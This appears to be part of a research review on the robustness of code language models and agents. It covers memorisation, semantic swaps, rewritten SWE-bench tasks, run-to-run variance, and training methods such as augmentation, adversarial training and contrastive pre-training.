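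How much a model forgets about code during fine-tuning seems to depend on the task. In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) fine-tuned PLBART on five tasks and probed it for properties such as data flow and misused variables. Fine-tuning on Python-to-Java translation preserved almost all of this information, while code generation and summarisation usually led to slightly larger losses. The losses were largest for defect and clone detection, and they suspect that models trained on these tasks rely on spurious features instead of syntax or meaning. A classifier can ignore most of the code because it only has to output a yes or a no, while a translation model has to reproduce the whole program.

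*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), a study of image models, connects distortion with shortcuts. It divides shortcut learning into two processes, strengthening a misleading feature and forgetting useful ones. The strengthening happened mostly in earlier layers and the forgetting in later ones. The forgetting resembles what happened to branching structure in UniXcoder, which stored it mainly in its highest layers.

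Still, a probe can't show that a model used the information it lost, or that losing it caused any errors. A model can also do badly on a task without having lost the relevant features. Shibaev and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on all the attention and feed-forward layers, with a rank of 128, eight times that of Liu and colleagues' adapters. Adapters this large had plenty of capacity to alter the model's features, yet much of the damage on other tasks came from output in the wrong format, which a model could produce with its features intact.

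### Mixing the old weights back in

If fine-tuning overwrites something useful, restoring part of the original model might bring it back. *Model soups* (2022) describes a method called WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

mixed weights = α × pre-trained weights + (1 − α) × fine-tuned weights

The method helped most of the image models that Hwang and colleagues tested. With an equal mix of original and fine-tuned weights, the ImageNet-1K model gained 3.6 points on the other variants, compared with 1.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. The LAION-2B model still lost 21.6 points with an equal mix. It lost only 2.4 when the original weights made up 90% of the mix, but that mix undoes most of the fine-tuning.

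*LM-Cocktail* (2023) merges a fine-tuned language model with its base model, and sometimes with models fine-tuned for other tasks, to preserve general abilities. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) proposes a related method that needs only one fine-tuned model, and tests it on image classifiers and on Qwen models answering mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It would take little compute to try these methods on a code model and test it on programs with renamed variables. An improvement would show that fine-tuning had done some harm, but not how, because mixing in the old weights can restore lost abilities and also weakens any shortcut learned during fine-tuning.

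### Where the explanations disagree about data size

All three explanations imply that varied data helps, so the finding that larger fine-tuning sets usually help code models can't decide between them. They differ more when only one thing changes:

| Change to fine-tuning | Coverage | Shortcuts | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples of the same kind, same number of updates | Little change | Little change, unless the model can learn from exceptions | Little change |
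| Same examples, more updates | Little change | The shortcut may get stronger | Worse, if damage builds up |
| More varied examples, same number of updates | Better on the variations added | Better if they break the link between the surface feature and the answer | Better if they cover new features |
| Lower layers frozen | Little change | Little change | Better |

The second row is the most direct test of the claim that long fine-tuning does harm. Existing results on data size cast doubt on that claim, since Liu and colleagues' models were least robust with the smallest training sets. But those sets had fewer tasks as well as leading to fewer updates, so the number of updates may not explain the result.

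In Wen and colleagues' tests of clone detection, renaming variables to random strings such as `IXSfZ` did much less damage than renaming them to plausible names. Random strings are further from anything in the training data, so if coverage were the only problem, they should do more damage. Shortcuts fit the result better, because only a plausible name can point to the wrong answer. However, this evidence comes from a single task.

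A further experiment could separate all three explanations. It would freeze the features of a brittle fine-tuned classifier and train a new output layer on a small set of examples in which names no longer predict the answer. If the classifier becomes robust, the useful features were still there and the old output layer was relying on a shortcut. If it stays brittle, the next step would be to repeat the test with the features from before fine-tuning. If that classifier is robust, fine-tuning destroyed useful features. If it is also brittle, the pre-trained model probably never had the features it needed, and more varied training data would be the obvious thing to try.

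## Where do the largest pre-trained models still fail?

Large pre-trained models fail most clearly when a familiar name no longer has its usual meaning. They also solve fewer problems in famous software projects after researchers replace the projects' names. Recent models mostly cope with milder rewrites, such as a reordered file or a different kind of loop. They usually lose a few percentage points, and repeated runs of one coding agent on the same task can differ by more than that.

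Broad pre-training partly causes this weakness. A model trained on millions of Python files learns that `len` returns a length, which is nearly always true. Its training data may also include the project that a benchmark uses. Both effects raise scores on ordinary code but stop helping when the names change.

### When `len` means `print`

Python lets a programmer reassign its built-in functions. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built a test around this:

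```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `print` measures length and `len` prints, so the correct body is `len(print(x))`, not the usual `print(len(x))`. Unlike a meaning-preserving transformation, the swap requires a model to change its answer.

The researchers took 1,000 functions from 559 GitHub projects and added a line to each that swapped two built-in functions it used. They then measured the probability that a model gave to two possible bodies: the original, which was now wrong, and a version with the two names exchanged, which was right. A model passed if it gave the right body the higher probability. A log loss also recorded how strongly it preferred the wrong one:

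loss = −ln( P(right body) / (P(right body) + P(wrong body)) )

A model with no preference has a loss of about 0.69. If the right body gets 1% of the combined probability, the loss is 4.6, and if it gets 0.1%, the loss is 6.9. The model fails in both cases, but a higher loss means it is more confident in its mistake.

Every model in this test preferred the wrong body every time. The families differed only in how the loss changed with size:

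| Model family | Parameters | Main training | Correlation between size and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 0.125 to 13 billion | Mostly English text | 0.94 |
| GPT-3 | 0.35 to 175 billion | Web text | 0.97 |
| InstructGPT | 0.35 to 175 billion | GPT-3, then human-written demonstrations | 0.94 |
| CodeGen-multi | 0.35 to 16 billion | Text, then several programming languages | 0.46 |
| CodeGen-mono | 0.35 to 16 billion | CodeGen-multi, then Python | 0.10 |
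| Codex | 12 and 175 billion | Code | −1.00 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.08 to 11 billion | Text, then many language tasks | 0.01 |

(The correlations use the logarithms of size and loss.)

In three of the four model families trained mainly on text (OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT), larger models were more confident in the wrong answer. The fourth, FLAN-T5, showed no clear trend. Size made little difference in the CodeGen families. The larger Codex model did better than the smaller one, but this is weak evidence of a trend because a correlation based on two models can only be 1 or −1.

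Further training often made models worse. CodeGen-mono, which was trained on extra Python, did worse than CodeGen-multi. OpenAI also fine-tuned the larger Codex model on English demonstrations, and the two resulting models did worse than a plain GPT-3 of the same size.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shortcuts, mostly associations between words, rather than on what the code means. Memorization may also play a part, because the wrong body is the original code of a function from a public GitHub project with at least 100 stars, and a larger model may have memorized it. When the researchers swapped functions that weren't built into Python, the GPT-3 models still preferred the wrong body, and the larger ones did so more strongly, but the preference was weaker overall than with built-in functions. This suggests that familiarity with the names matters too, since a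 model that had only memorized the original code should prefer it about equally in both cases.

The chat models didn't report probabilities, so the researchers showed them both programs and asked which was more likely to be correct. Two early Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%. However, the prompt required the models to reply with only the program's number, so they couldn't work through the swap first. The researchers also gave GPT-4 hints in a few manual conversations, and it still failed.

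### Have newer models taken the test?

No one seems to have published a rerun of the identifier swap on current models. The newest models tested were GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, both from 2023, so the results give little evidence about models that reason at length before they answer. Such models may well do much better, because the swap is visible on the first line.

Two later studies use a similar idea. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gives a model the written rules of a small programming language and then swaps the meanings of the language's symbols. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses the same design, with `+` meaning subtraction and `<` meaning "greater than", to test whether a model can predict if a program will run or break a rule. Both studies also include a version that replaces the usual symbols with unfamiliar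 ones.

Comparing a model's results on swapped and unfamiliar symbols can show why it fails. A model that does well with unfamiliar symbols but badly with swapped ones can follow the rules but reverts to the old meanings. A model that does badly with both probably can't apply the rules at all. The 2025 paper concludes, as its title indicates, that models depend more on patterns learned in pre-training than on the rules they are given.

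*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested newer models on older tasks where larger models had done worse than small ones. Reasoning for longer did little harm on those tasks. This is mildly encouraging, but it concerns reasoning length, not model size.

### How much do models gain from having seen a problem?

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tried to measure memorisation advantage, their term for the difference between a model's performance on problems it saw in training and on similar ones it didn't. Developers rarely publish their training data, so the paper relies on an indirect sign. It assumes that a small change to a memorised problem causes a sudden loss of performance, while a model that has learned the general method gets worse gradually.

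They changed each problem in up to five increasingly strong steps, by paraphrasing a description or giving more and more variables random names. The model answered three times at each step. Then:

sensitivity = the largest fall in average performance from one step to the next

The study covered eight open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters and 19 benchmarks. Typical sensitivities were:

| Task | Sensitivity |
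|---|---|
| Summarising code | Below 0.3 |
| Writing code | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Writing tests | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Repairing programs, Defects4J | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Repairing programs, other benchmarks | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Finding vulnerabilities, CVEFixes | Below 0.1 |
| Finding vulnerabilities, other benchmarks | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The clearest sign of memorisation was StarCoder's sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems included in its training data. Other models were much less sensitive on APPS. StarCoder's training data also included CodeContests, another benchmark in the study, but its sensitivity there was not unusually high, so training on a benchmark evidently doesn't always lead to high sensitivity.

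Many researchers suspect that CVEFixes and Defects4J, two old public collections, have leaked into training data. Djiré and colleagues take the low sensitivities on these collections as a sign that models may have learned general patterns instead of memorising examples. This evidence is weak because, as they note, a model that saw many copies of a problem might tolerate small changes to it without having learned anything general.

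A model may also show high sensitivity because it lacks the knowledge to solve a harder variant, rather than because it memorized the original problem. Because the measure uses the largest drop, random differences among the three answers tend to raise it. The measure seems more useful for spotting an odd case like StarCoder on APPS than for estimating how much of a score comes from memorization. The study didn't include any of the largest models.

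### Rewriting famous repositories

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) tested newer and stronger models on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix 500 real issues from popular Python projects.

They first checked what the models remembered. Without showing any code, they gave the model each issue's description piece by piece and looked in its replies for details it had not been given. For every model, they found clear signs of memory in more than 65% of the issues. In more than 18%, the model recalled part of the fix or its tests. General knowledge of a project might be enough to guess which file needs fixing, but it is unlikely to produce the exact lines of a fix.

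They then rewrote the tasks in four ways. They reworded the issue, replaced the project's own names (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), changed the order of functions within files, and rewrote the code near the fix in an equivalent form. For the changes to the code itself, they kept only versions in which the original bug remained and all the previously passing tests still passed. Each model worked through the same simple agent program. The shares of issues solved were:

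| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names replaced | Order changed | Code rewritten | All four | Relative drop, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% | 8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 42.3% | 25% |

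(Gemini's results cover only the 300 issues with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its drop isn't comparable with the others.)

Replacing the names did most of the damage, and for DeepSeek it accounted for the whole loss. Rewording the issue hardly mattered.

With all four changes, the agents also took 62% to 116% more actions on average. For the two models that the researchers analysed in detail, over 80% of the extra actions went into finding and examining code. On one Django issue, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix. DeepSeek explored the most and lost the smallest share of its solutions, which suggests that an agent can partly make up for missing cues by exploring the code.

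### Lost memory or misleading names?

Replacing names could lower a model's score by stopping it from recognising a project it remembers, but also by making the code harder to read. A reader can infer from the name `QuerySet` that the object relates to a set of queries, while `LedgerSuite` is misleading. Even a programmer who had never seen Django would probably be slower with the renamed version.

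To separate these effects, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues that were newer than the model, so it couldn't have memorised their fixes. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both before and after the rewriting. If the rewritten code were harder to work with, the model's accuracy should have dropped here too.

The result weakly favours memory as the explanation. If the model had suffered the same 24% relative drop as on the older issues, it would have lost only four or five of those 19, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The number of actions may be better evidence. It rose by 8% on the new issues and by 76% on the old ones, so the rewriting seems to have removed something that helped mainly with the old ones.

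An experiment with more sensible names suggests the opposite. *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used 25 tasks from two Java projects. Drăgoi renamed an average of about 900 classes, methods and variables per task, using a language model to suggest names that still fitted what each one did. One further version also changed the control flow, and another changed both the control flow and the order of the methods.

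The agents in this test, Claude Code and Codex, showed no significant loss. Claude Code's average score was 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points higher on the rewritten versions, and Codex's changed by −0.3 to +1.3 points. Renaming seems to do little harm if the new names are still informative, which suggests that much of the loss on SWE-bench came from misleading names.

That comparison has its own problems. The two Java projects are less famous than Django, so the agents had probably memorized less about them. The thesis also scored agents by the share of tests passed, and many of those tests passed before the agent changed anything. An agent could therefore score well without fixing the issue, which makes drops in performance harder to see.

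A better experiment would rewrite famous and brand-new projects twice, once with informative new names and once with unrelated ones. If the agents depend on memory, both kinds of renaming should hurt them on the famous projects and have little effect on the new ones. If readability is the problem, only the unrelated names should hurt them, on famous and new projects alike.

### Variation between runs

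An agent's score can vary between identical runs, so a small drop may be due to chance. Drăgoi ran each agent ten times on every version of each task. The standard deviation of the score across identical runs averaged 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 points for Codex. Both are larger than any average difference the rewriting made.

Most of this variation came from 78 runs that scored zero because the final code didn't compile. These runs were spread evenly over the original and rewritten versions. Among runs whose code compiled, every average was within 0.3 points of the original.

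The lack of a significant drop in scores doesn't prove that the agents are robust, so Drăgoi also tested whether scores before and after rewriting were within 2.5 points of each other, close enough to count as equal. The scores met this standard in 19 of 25 tasks for Claude Code and 13 of 24 for Codex. Results for the remaining tasks were too noisy to tell. Token use varied even more than success. On the fully rewritten version of one task, Codex used between 1.7 million and 19.1 million tokens over ten runs that all had the same score.

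*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used enough runs to detect smaller effects. It tested four models in each of two agent programs, mini-SWE agent and OpenCode, on 54 issues from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. For each issue, each model in each program made 20 attempts at the original version and one at each of 20 rewritten versions, for a total of 17,280 runs.

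Each rewritten version combined three changes chosen at random from a set of 14. Some changes resembled ordinary edits, such as swapping the branches of an if-statement. Others made the code stranger, such as splitting a string into parts or adding a method that never runs but has a name taken from the issue. File and class names stayed the same, so a model could still recognise the project.

The success rate fell by about 2 percentage points on average, from about 81%. It fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark, and in six of them the fall was too large to be explained by variation between runs. Chance alone would produce about one such fall in 16 combinations, so the effect is real but small. These losses are smaller than those Chen, Yang and colleagues found, as expected if names matter most.

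### Rankings that depend on the agent program

The four models in Mahmud and colleagues' study had no consistent robustness ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B had the smallest loss of the four in mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) and the largest in OpenCode (5.2 points). On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.7 points in mini-SWE agent, the largest loss in the study, but lost less than any other model in OpenCode.

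Some of this reshuffling may be noise. With 28 issues and 20 runs of each kind, the 95% margin of error for one of these averages is, by a rough calculation, up to four or five points. A few issues can also have a large effect. Three of the 26 issues from SWE-bench Pro account for about two-thirds of Opus's 6.7-point loss.

The difference between the agent programs was more consistent. Averaged over the four models, mini-SWE agent lost 1.25 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.88 on SWE-bench Pro, while OpenCode lost 1.65 and 3.65. Mini-SWE agent, the simpler program, lost less even on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenCode solved more of the original issues. A company choosing a model for robustness should therefore test it in the agent program it plans to use.

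Mahmud and colleagues also read 20 records of what the agents did, and the failures they describe look more like confusion than lost memory. Opus searched a project for a word from the issue and was misled by unused text that contained it. Kimi K2.5 saw a test fail, wrongly blamed a piece of text that the rewriting had split, and submitted an incorrect fix. MiniMax M2.5 noticed that the latest recorded change had made the code odd and undid it. Where agents can undo the rewriting, the measured loss will understate the harm it would otherwise have caused.

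### Predicting what rewritten code returns

Tests on single short functions avoid the complications of agents. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked 14 models to predict what short Python programs return. They changed the programs' structure, for example by swapping for-loops and while-loops or adding dead code. Separately, they replaced the variable names with common names from unrelated projects.

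| Model | Original | Structure changed | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 66.1% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |

Most models were fairly robust, especially to renaming, which lowered the scores of the 13 models other than GPT-5.2 by an average of 2.8 points. Gemini 3 Pro did best. When the researchers varied the inputs instead of the programs, it predicted every output correctly for 97% of the programs.

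Memorisation may not explain GPT-5.2's fall of more than 20 points, even though the model was nearly perfect on a public benchmark and much worse on altered versions of it. In the same paper, models were also given a longer prompt that told them to watch for errors and keep track of data types. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 scored only 76.2% on the original programs with their original inputs, about the same as on the rewritten code. The other two leading models did as well as before.

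The rewriting may not have caused the drop. About 76% could be GPT-5.2's normal score under these settings, and the 99% could be the unusual result. The model may have memorized answers that it could reproduce only when given the benchmark's exact prompt, or something else may have differed between the runs. The longer prompt also led it to predict errors that didn't happen, but only in about 4% of cases. Repeating the original test with several slightly different prompts would help show whether the 99% was unusual. For now, GPT-5.2's result is weak evidence that rewriting code makes a leading model fail.

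### A repair benchmark that tests only small models

*HEJ-Robust*, the program repair benchmark from May 2026, tested only small fine-tuned versions of CodeT5 and PLBART. Its summary can mislead readers because it refers to recent large language models and reports drops of over 50% under several kinds of rewrite. Rabbi and Yang warn that the results may not carry over to agents or to models trained to follow instructions.

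Only one of the eight rewrites, renaming a local variable, caused score drops of over 50%. Renaming the method lowered scores by 3% to 8%, and renaming a parameter changed them by less than 6% in either direction. Rabbi and Yang suggest that fine-tuned models rely heavily on patterns in names. That doesn't explain why renaming parameters had so little effect, since the same procedure chose all the new names.

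The published scores also seem to have the wrong denominator. In the test with seven bugs, some models score 12.5% (1/8) or 22.22% (2/9), which can't be shares of seven. The calculation seems to have added the number of repaired bugs to the total. The scores for local variables fit the same pattern. If that is what happened, the large CodeT5 repaired 31 of 100 bugs before the renaming and 13 after, a loss of 58% instead of the published 51%.

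Scores for similarity between the models' code and the reference solutions barely changed under any of the rewrites, so a study that relied on these scores would have missed the losses.

### Reworded programming problems

The largest reported drops for a leading model come from *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), which used Llama 3.1 8B to reword 100 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated how well each kind of rewrite preserved the problem's logic, from 1 to 10. Before the rewording, Claude solved 90% of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 95%.

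| Rewrite | Logic preserved, out of 10 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after | Gemini 2.5 Flash, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told as a story | 8.9 | 63.4% | 97.4% |
| Turned into a game | 8.0 | 50.0% | 96.9% |
| Moved to another setting | 7.1 | 35.7% | 89.8% |
| Examples changed | 6.7 | 62.9% | 93.1% |
| Distracting constraint added | 3.8 | 47.9% | 95.5% |

Some of the rewrites changed the task. The added constraints were meant to be irrelevant, but a rating of 3.8 suggests that many weren't. In two further tests, the rewrite partly or fully reversed the goal, for example from maximising to minimising. Many of the test cases still expected the original answer, so a model could fail by following the new instructions or pass by ignoring them. The model that reworded the problems had solved only 19 of the 100 originals, so it may have garbled others.

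Altered tasks don't explain Claude's losses on the stories, though, because Gemini still solved nearly all of those problems. The stories therefore probably contained what a solver needed, although Gemini might have recognised some well-known problems and written the usual solution. Roh and colleagues found that Claude sometimes restated the new problem correctly and then wrote code for a much simpler one. No other model in the study fell nearly as far, so the weakness looks specific to Claude, or to the way it was set up, rather than general to large models.

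Several weaker models appeared to improve after the rewording, by as much as 35 points, but most of that gain is doubtful. The overall scores contain fractions of a percent that 100 pass-or-fail results can't produce, so they may count something other than solved problems. The paper's separate results for easy, medium and hard problems imply that Llama 3.1 solved 22 of the 100 reworded problems, not the 44.7% in the overall table. It solved 19 before the rewording, so its gain would be three problems. The same calculation gives 41 for Claude, a larger fall than the table shows.

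Rewording lowered scores far less in the 2026 SWE-bench tests, by 2 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and not at all for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini. Chen, Yang and colleagues used newer models, and they also had a second model check each reworded issue for missing requirements before an engineer gave it a final review.

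## Can different training data make small models as robust as large ones?

Different training data can sometimes make small models as robust as large ones, but mainly against the kinds of change that the data covers. After training on transformed code, a 2-billion-parameter generator was more robust than an untuned 6-billion-parameter model from the same family in all four of ReCode's perturbation categories. However, training vulnerability detectors on one kind of rewrite did not protect them against other kinds. Nobody seems to have compared a robustly trained small model with the best large models of late 2026 on the same perturbed code.

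If changing only the training data fixes a model's weakness, size wasn't the main obstacle, as when Code Llama learned to ignore irrelevant tables. A failure is harder to interpret, because different data might have worked.

### Adding transformed copies

The simplest method is data augmentation, which transforms training examples without changing their meaning and trains the model on the results. For a classifier, the label stays the same, since a vulnerable function is still vulnerable after the variable `total` is renamed to `VAR_0`.

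*CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that code generators need more care. If a training example renames a variable to `VAR_0` in the first half of a function, it must also rename it in the second half. The model should tolerate typos and dead code without learning to write them, so CodeFort keeps these added tokens in the input but leaves them out of the training loss.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of CodeGen-mono on public code that the models hadn't seen. In the augmented version, a quarter of the examples carried one or two of ReCode's perturbations. The full CodeFort method keeps every original example and adds perturbed copies beside some of them. It also uses logit pairing, which penalises the model if its predictions for the next token differ between the original and the copy:

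penalty = sum over unchanged tokens of KL(prediction from the original, prediction from the copy)

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A variant of the penalty hides some variable and function names from the model, so that it relies on them less.

The table shows clean accuracy and then worst-case robustness over ten versions of each perturbation, averaged over the four categories:

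| Training | 350M | 2B | 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 21.9% → 4.3% | 38.1% → 11.7% | 44.3% → 13.7% |
| Fine-tuned on unperturbed code | 23.7% → 7.5% | 39.6% → 16.7% | 47.3% → 20.2% |
| Fine-tuned with simple augmentation | 24.1% → 10.6% | 38.8% → 22.9% | 45.3% → 28.1% |
| Full CodeFort | 24.7% → 12.5% | 38.3% → 23.2% | 45.5% → 29.6% |

Simple augmentation accounted for most of CodeFort's robustness gain over fine-tuning on unperturbed code. Averaged over the three model sizes, worst-case robustness rose from 9.9% to 14.8% with unperturbed code and to 20.5% with augmentation, and the rest of CodeFort added only 1.2 points. Compared with fine-tuning on unperturbed code, the full method lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points for the 6B model and 1.3 for the 2B model, but raised it by 1.0 for the 350M model.

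The syntax category gives the clearest evidence that data was the problem. The original models scored 1.1%, 1.6% and 2.2% there, from smallest to largest, so size hardly helped. Fine-tuning the 6B model on unperturbed code raised its score only to 2.6%, but augmentation raised it to 27.7%. On docstrings, however, fine-tuning on unperturbed code produced most of the 6B model's improvement, much as it did for reworded requests in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

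### A small trained model beside larger untrained ones

CodeFort's results also allow a direct comparison between a robustly trained small model and larger ones. These are the worst-case scores by category:

| Model | Docstrings | Function names | Syntax | Format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M, full CodeFort | 9.7% | 8.1% | 10.7% | 21.6% | 12.5% |
| 2B, original | 11.0% | 9.8% | 1.6% | 24.5% | 11.7% |
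| 2B, full CodeFort | 19.2% | 17.1% | 21.9% | 34.4% | 23.2% |
| 6B, original | 12.8% | 14.4% | 2.2% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| 6B, unperturbed code | 20.2% | 22.2% | 2.6% | 35.8% | 20.2% |

On average, the trained 350M model beat an untuned model almost six times its size, but only because it did better on syntax. It was behind in the other three categories.

The trained 2B model's advantage over the original 6B model is more convincing because it holds in every category. But part of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. After fine-tuning on unperturbed code, the 6B model did better than the trained 2B model in every category except syntax.

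Model size still mattered with better training data. With full CodeFort training, the relative drop was 49% for the 350M model, 40% for the 2B model and 35% for the 6B model. An engineer who can afford to train and run the 6B model this way would still do better with it.

All these gains were measured on perturbations from ReCode, which also supplied the training perturbations. The study doesn't show whether the gains would hold for new kinds of perturbations.

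### Training against a search

Adversarial training, which Howe and colleagues used on text classifiers, trains on the most damaging rewrites instead of random ones. If R(x) is the set of allowed rewrites of a program x with the correct answer y, the aim is to choose the model's weights θ so as to minimise

average over (x, y) of [ the largest loss(θ, x′, y) for any x′ in R(x) ]

In practice, the method uses the worst rewrite it finds, because no search can try every rewrite of a real program. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) describes two versions. The first mixes original and adversarial examples throughout training, which makes training about three times slower. The second, adversarial fine-tuning, trains the model normally and then makes one pass through adversarial versions of the training examples.

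Yang and colleagues used a similar method to defend models against ALERT, their own renaming search. They added at most one adversarial example for each training input and fine-tuned the models on the enlarged set. CodeBERT was then correct on 87.59% of the examples that had fooled it, and GraphCodeBERT on 92.32%. These figures probably overstate the gain in robustness, because the test reused examples that the search had found against the old models. A new search against the retrained models might well find other names that fool them.

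*Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reviews 68 papers, only nine of which are on defending code models against adversarial inputs. One method, CARROT, repeatedly adds new adversarial examples during training and made models 5.3 times as robust on average, by its developers' measure. Another, SPACE, alters the numbers that represent a name instead of trying actual names, so it can use ordinary gradient calculations to find a damaging change. This is much easier than searching through words. The review also covers work by Improta and colleagues, who augmented task descriptions and improved accuracy on both perturbed and ordinary descriptions.

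*A comparative study of adversarial training methods for neural models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful study in the review for anyone planning such training. It compared five kinds of adversarial training on code summarisation and authorship attribution. According to Chen and colleagues, starting from a pre-trained model saved training time. It also gave better robustness than methods with a combined loss for clean and adversarial examples, and about the same robustness as mixing the two kinds of example. Adversarial fine-tuning brought no further improvement after a few epochs (passes through the data).

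These findings may not apply directly to models like CodeBERT. The study used code2seq and an authorship classifier, so "pre-trained" probably means already trained on ordinary examples of the task, not broadly pre-trained on code. The result on epochs shows only that long fine-tuning stops improving robustness, not that it harms it. The study also found that the types of transformation in the training data strongly affected the final robustness, and that examples that fooled the model mattered more than other perturbed ones.

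### Pulling equivalent programs together

Augmentation teaches a classifier to give two versions of a program the same answer. Contrastive learning goes further by making the model represent the two versions in nearly the same way. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used contrastive learning in a method called InvPT, which continues the pre-training of small encoders before fine-tuning.

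InvPT first rewrites Java and Python functions with six kinds of transformation. It gives variables random names, converts between for-loops and while-loops, writes out shorthand such as `x++` and `x += 1` in full, and reverses if-statements. The encoder then learns to fill in hidden tokens in both the original and the rewritten code, as in ordinary pre-training. At the same time, a contrastive loss compares the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent whole functions. For a function i and another version of it, p, the loss is

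−ln( e^(s(i, p)/0.1) / sum over all other functions j in the batch of e^(s(i, j)/0.1) )

where s is the similarity of two vectors, at most 1, and the sum includes p. Suppose the batch holds only i, p and one unrelated function. If i has a similarity of 0.5 with p and 0.4 with the unrelated function, the loss is about 0.31. If training moves these to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.0003. When several versions of a function appear in one batch, InvPT treats them all as matches. A common older form of the loss would push some of them apart.

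He and colleagues applied InvPT to four encoders with about 125 million parameters each, then fine-tuned them in the usual way. In the clone detection test, a model has to find programs that solve the same problem. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are averages over four collections of programs. The rewritten programs had gone through all the applicable transformations, one on top of another:

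| Model | Parameters | Original programs | Rewritten programs | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 125M | 75.7 | 48.7 | 36% |
| CodeBERT with InvPT | 125M | 78.7 | 55.8 | 29% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125M | 77.8 | 52.1 | 33% |
| GraphCodeBERT with InvPT | 125M | 80.3 | 59.3 | 26% |
| CodeSage | 1.3B | 65.8 | 31.5 | 52% |

InvPT raised the score on rewritten programs in all 16 combinations of encoder and collection, by a median of 8.1 points. Scores on the unmodified programs rose in 15 of the 16, so there was no general trade-off between the two. Robustness also improved on C and C++ programs, although InvPT's own training used only Java and Python.

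However, InvPT recovered a median of only 29.6% of the points lost to rewriting in clone detection, and only 8.7% in recognising which problem a program solves. The tests also used the same six kinds of transformation as the training, though in new combinations. Each result comes from a single run.

It is less clear which part of InvPT helped. He et al. call the contrastive loss the main source of the gains. But when they removed it and kept the transformed code, CodeBERT's average score on rewritten programs still rose from 48.7 to 52.6, a little over half of the gain from the full method, which scored 55.8. Some of that improvement may come from extra training on Java and Python. The study can't rule this out because it has no version that continued pre-training on unmodified code alone.

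CodeSage did worst despite having about ten times as many parameters, which shows that a larger encoder with different pre-training can be less robust. Even the untreated CodeBERT beat it on every collection, so its low score is weak evidence about InvPT.

A similar contrastive loss raised the worst-case score of CodeFort's 350M generator only from 7.5% to 7.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one vector for a whole program is too coarse for a model that has to predict each token. A generator also has to track new variable names, which a clone detector should ignore.

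### Learning to write equivalent programs

In *SEMREP*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had the model produce the rewrites itself. In the first stage of training, it receives a program and writes a different one that behaves the same way. It earns a reward if the new program compiles and another if its outputs match the original's on a set of tests. Exact copies don't count. The second stage trains the model to edit programs by following instructions. In use, the model first writes an equivalent version of the user's program and then makes the requested edit.

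Their comparison controls for the amount of training. A baseline built on the same model, QwQ-32B, had as many training iterations in total but spent them all on editing. On EditBench, a set of real editing requests, the results were:

| Model | Solved, original | Solved, perturbed | Same result before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.9% | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| QwQ-32B, trained only on editing | 53.7% | 50.9% | 75.0% |
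| QwQ-32B with SemRep | 57.4% | 53.7% | 88.9% |
| o4-mini, from OpenAI | 57.4% | 53.7% | 83.3% |

SemRep made the model more consistent. The percentages imply 108 tasks, so 12 results changed under perturbation, compared with 27 for the editing baseline. But the relative drop didn't improve. It was 6.5% with SemRep and 5.2% for the baseline, a difference of about one task.

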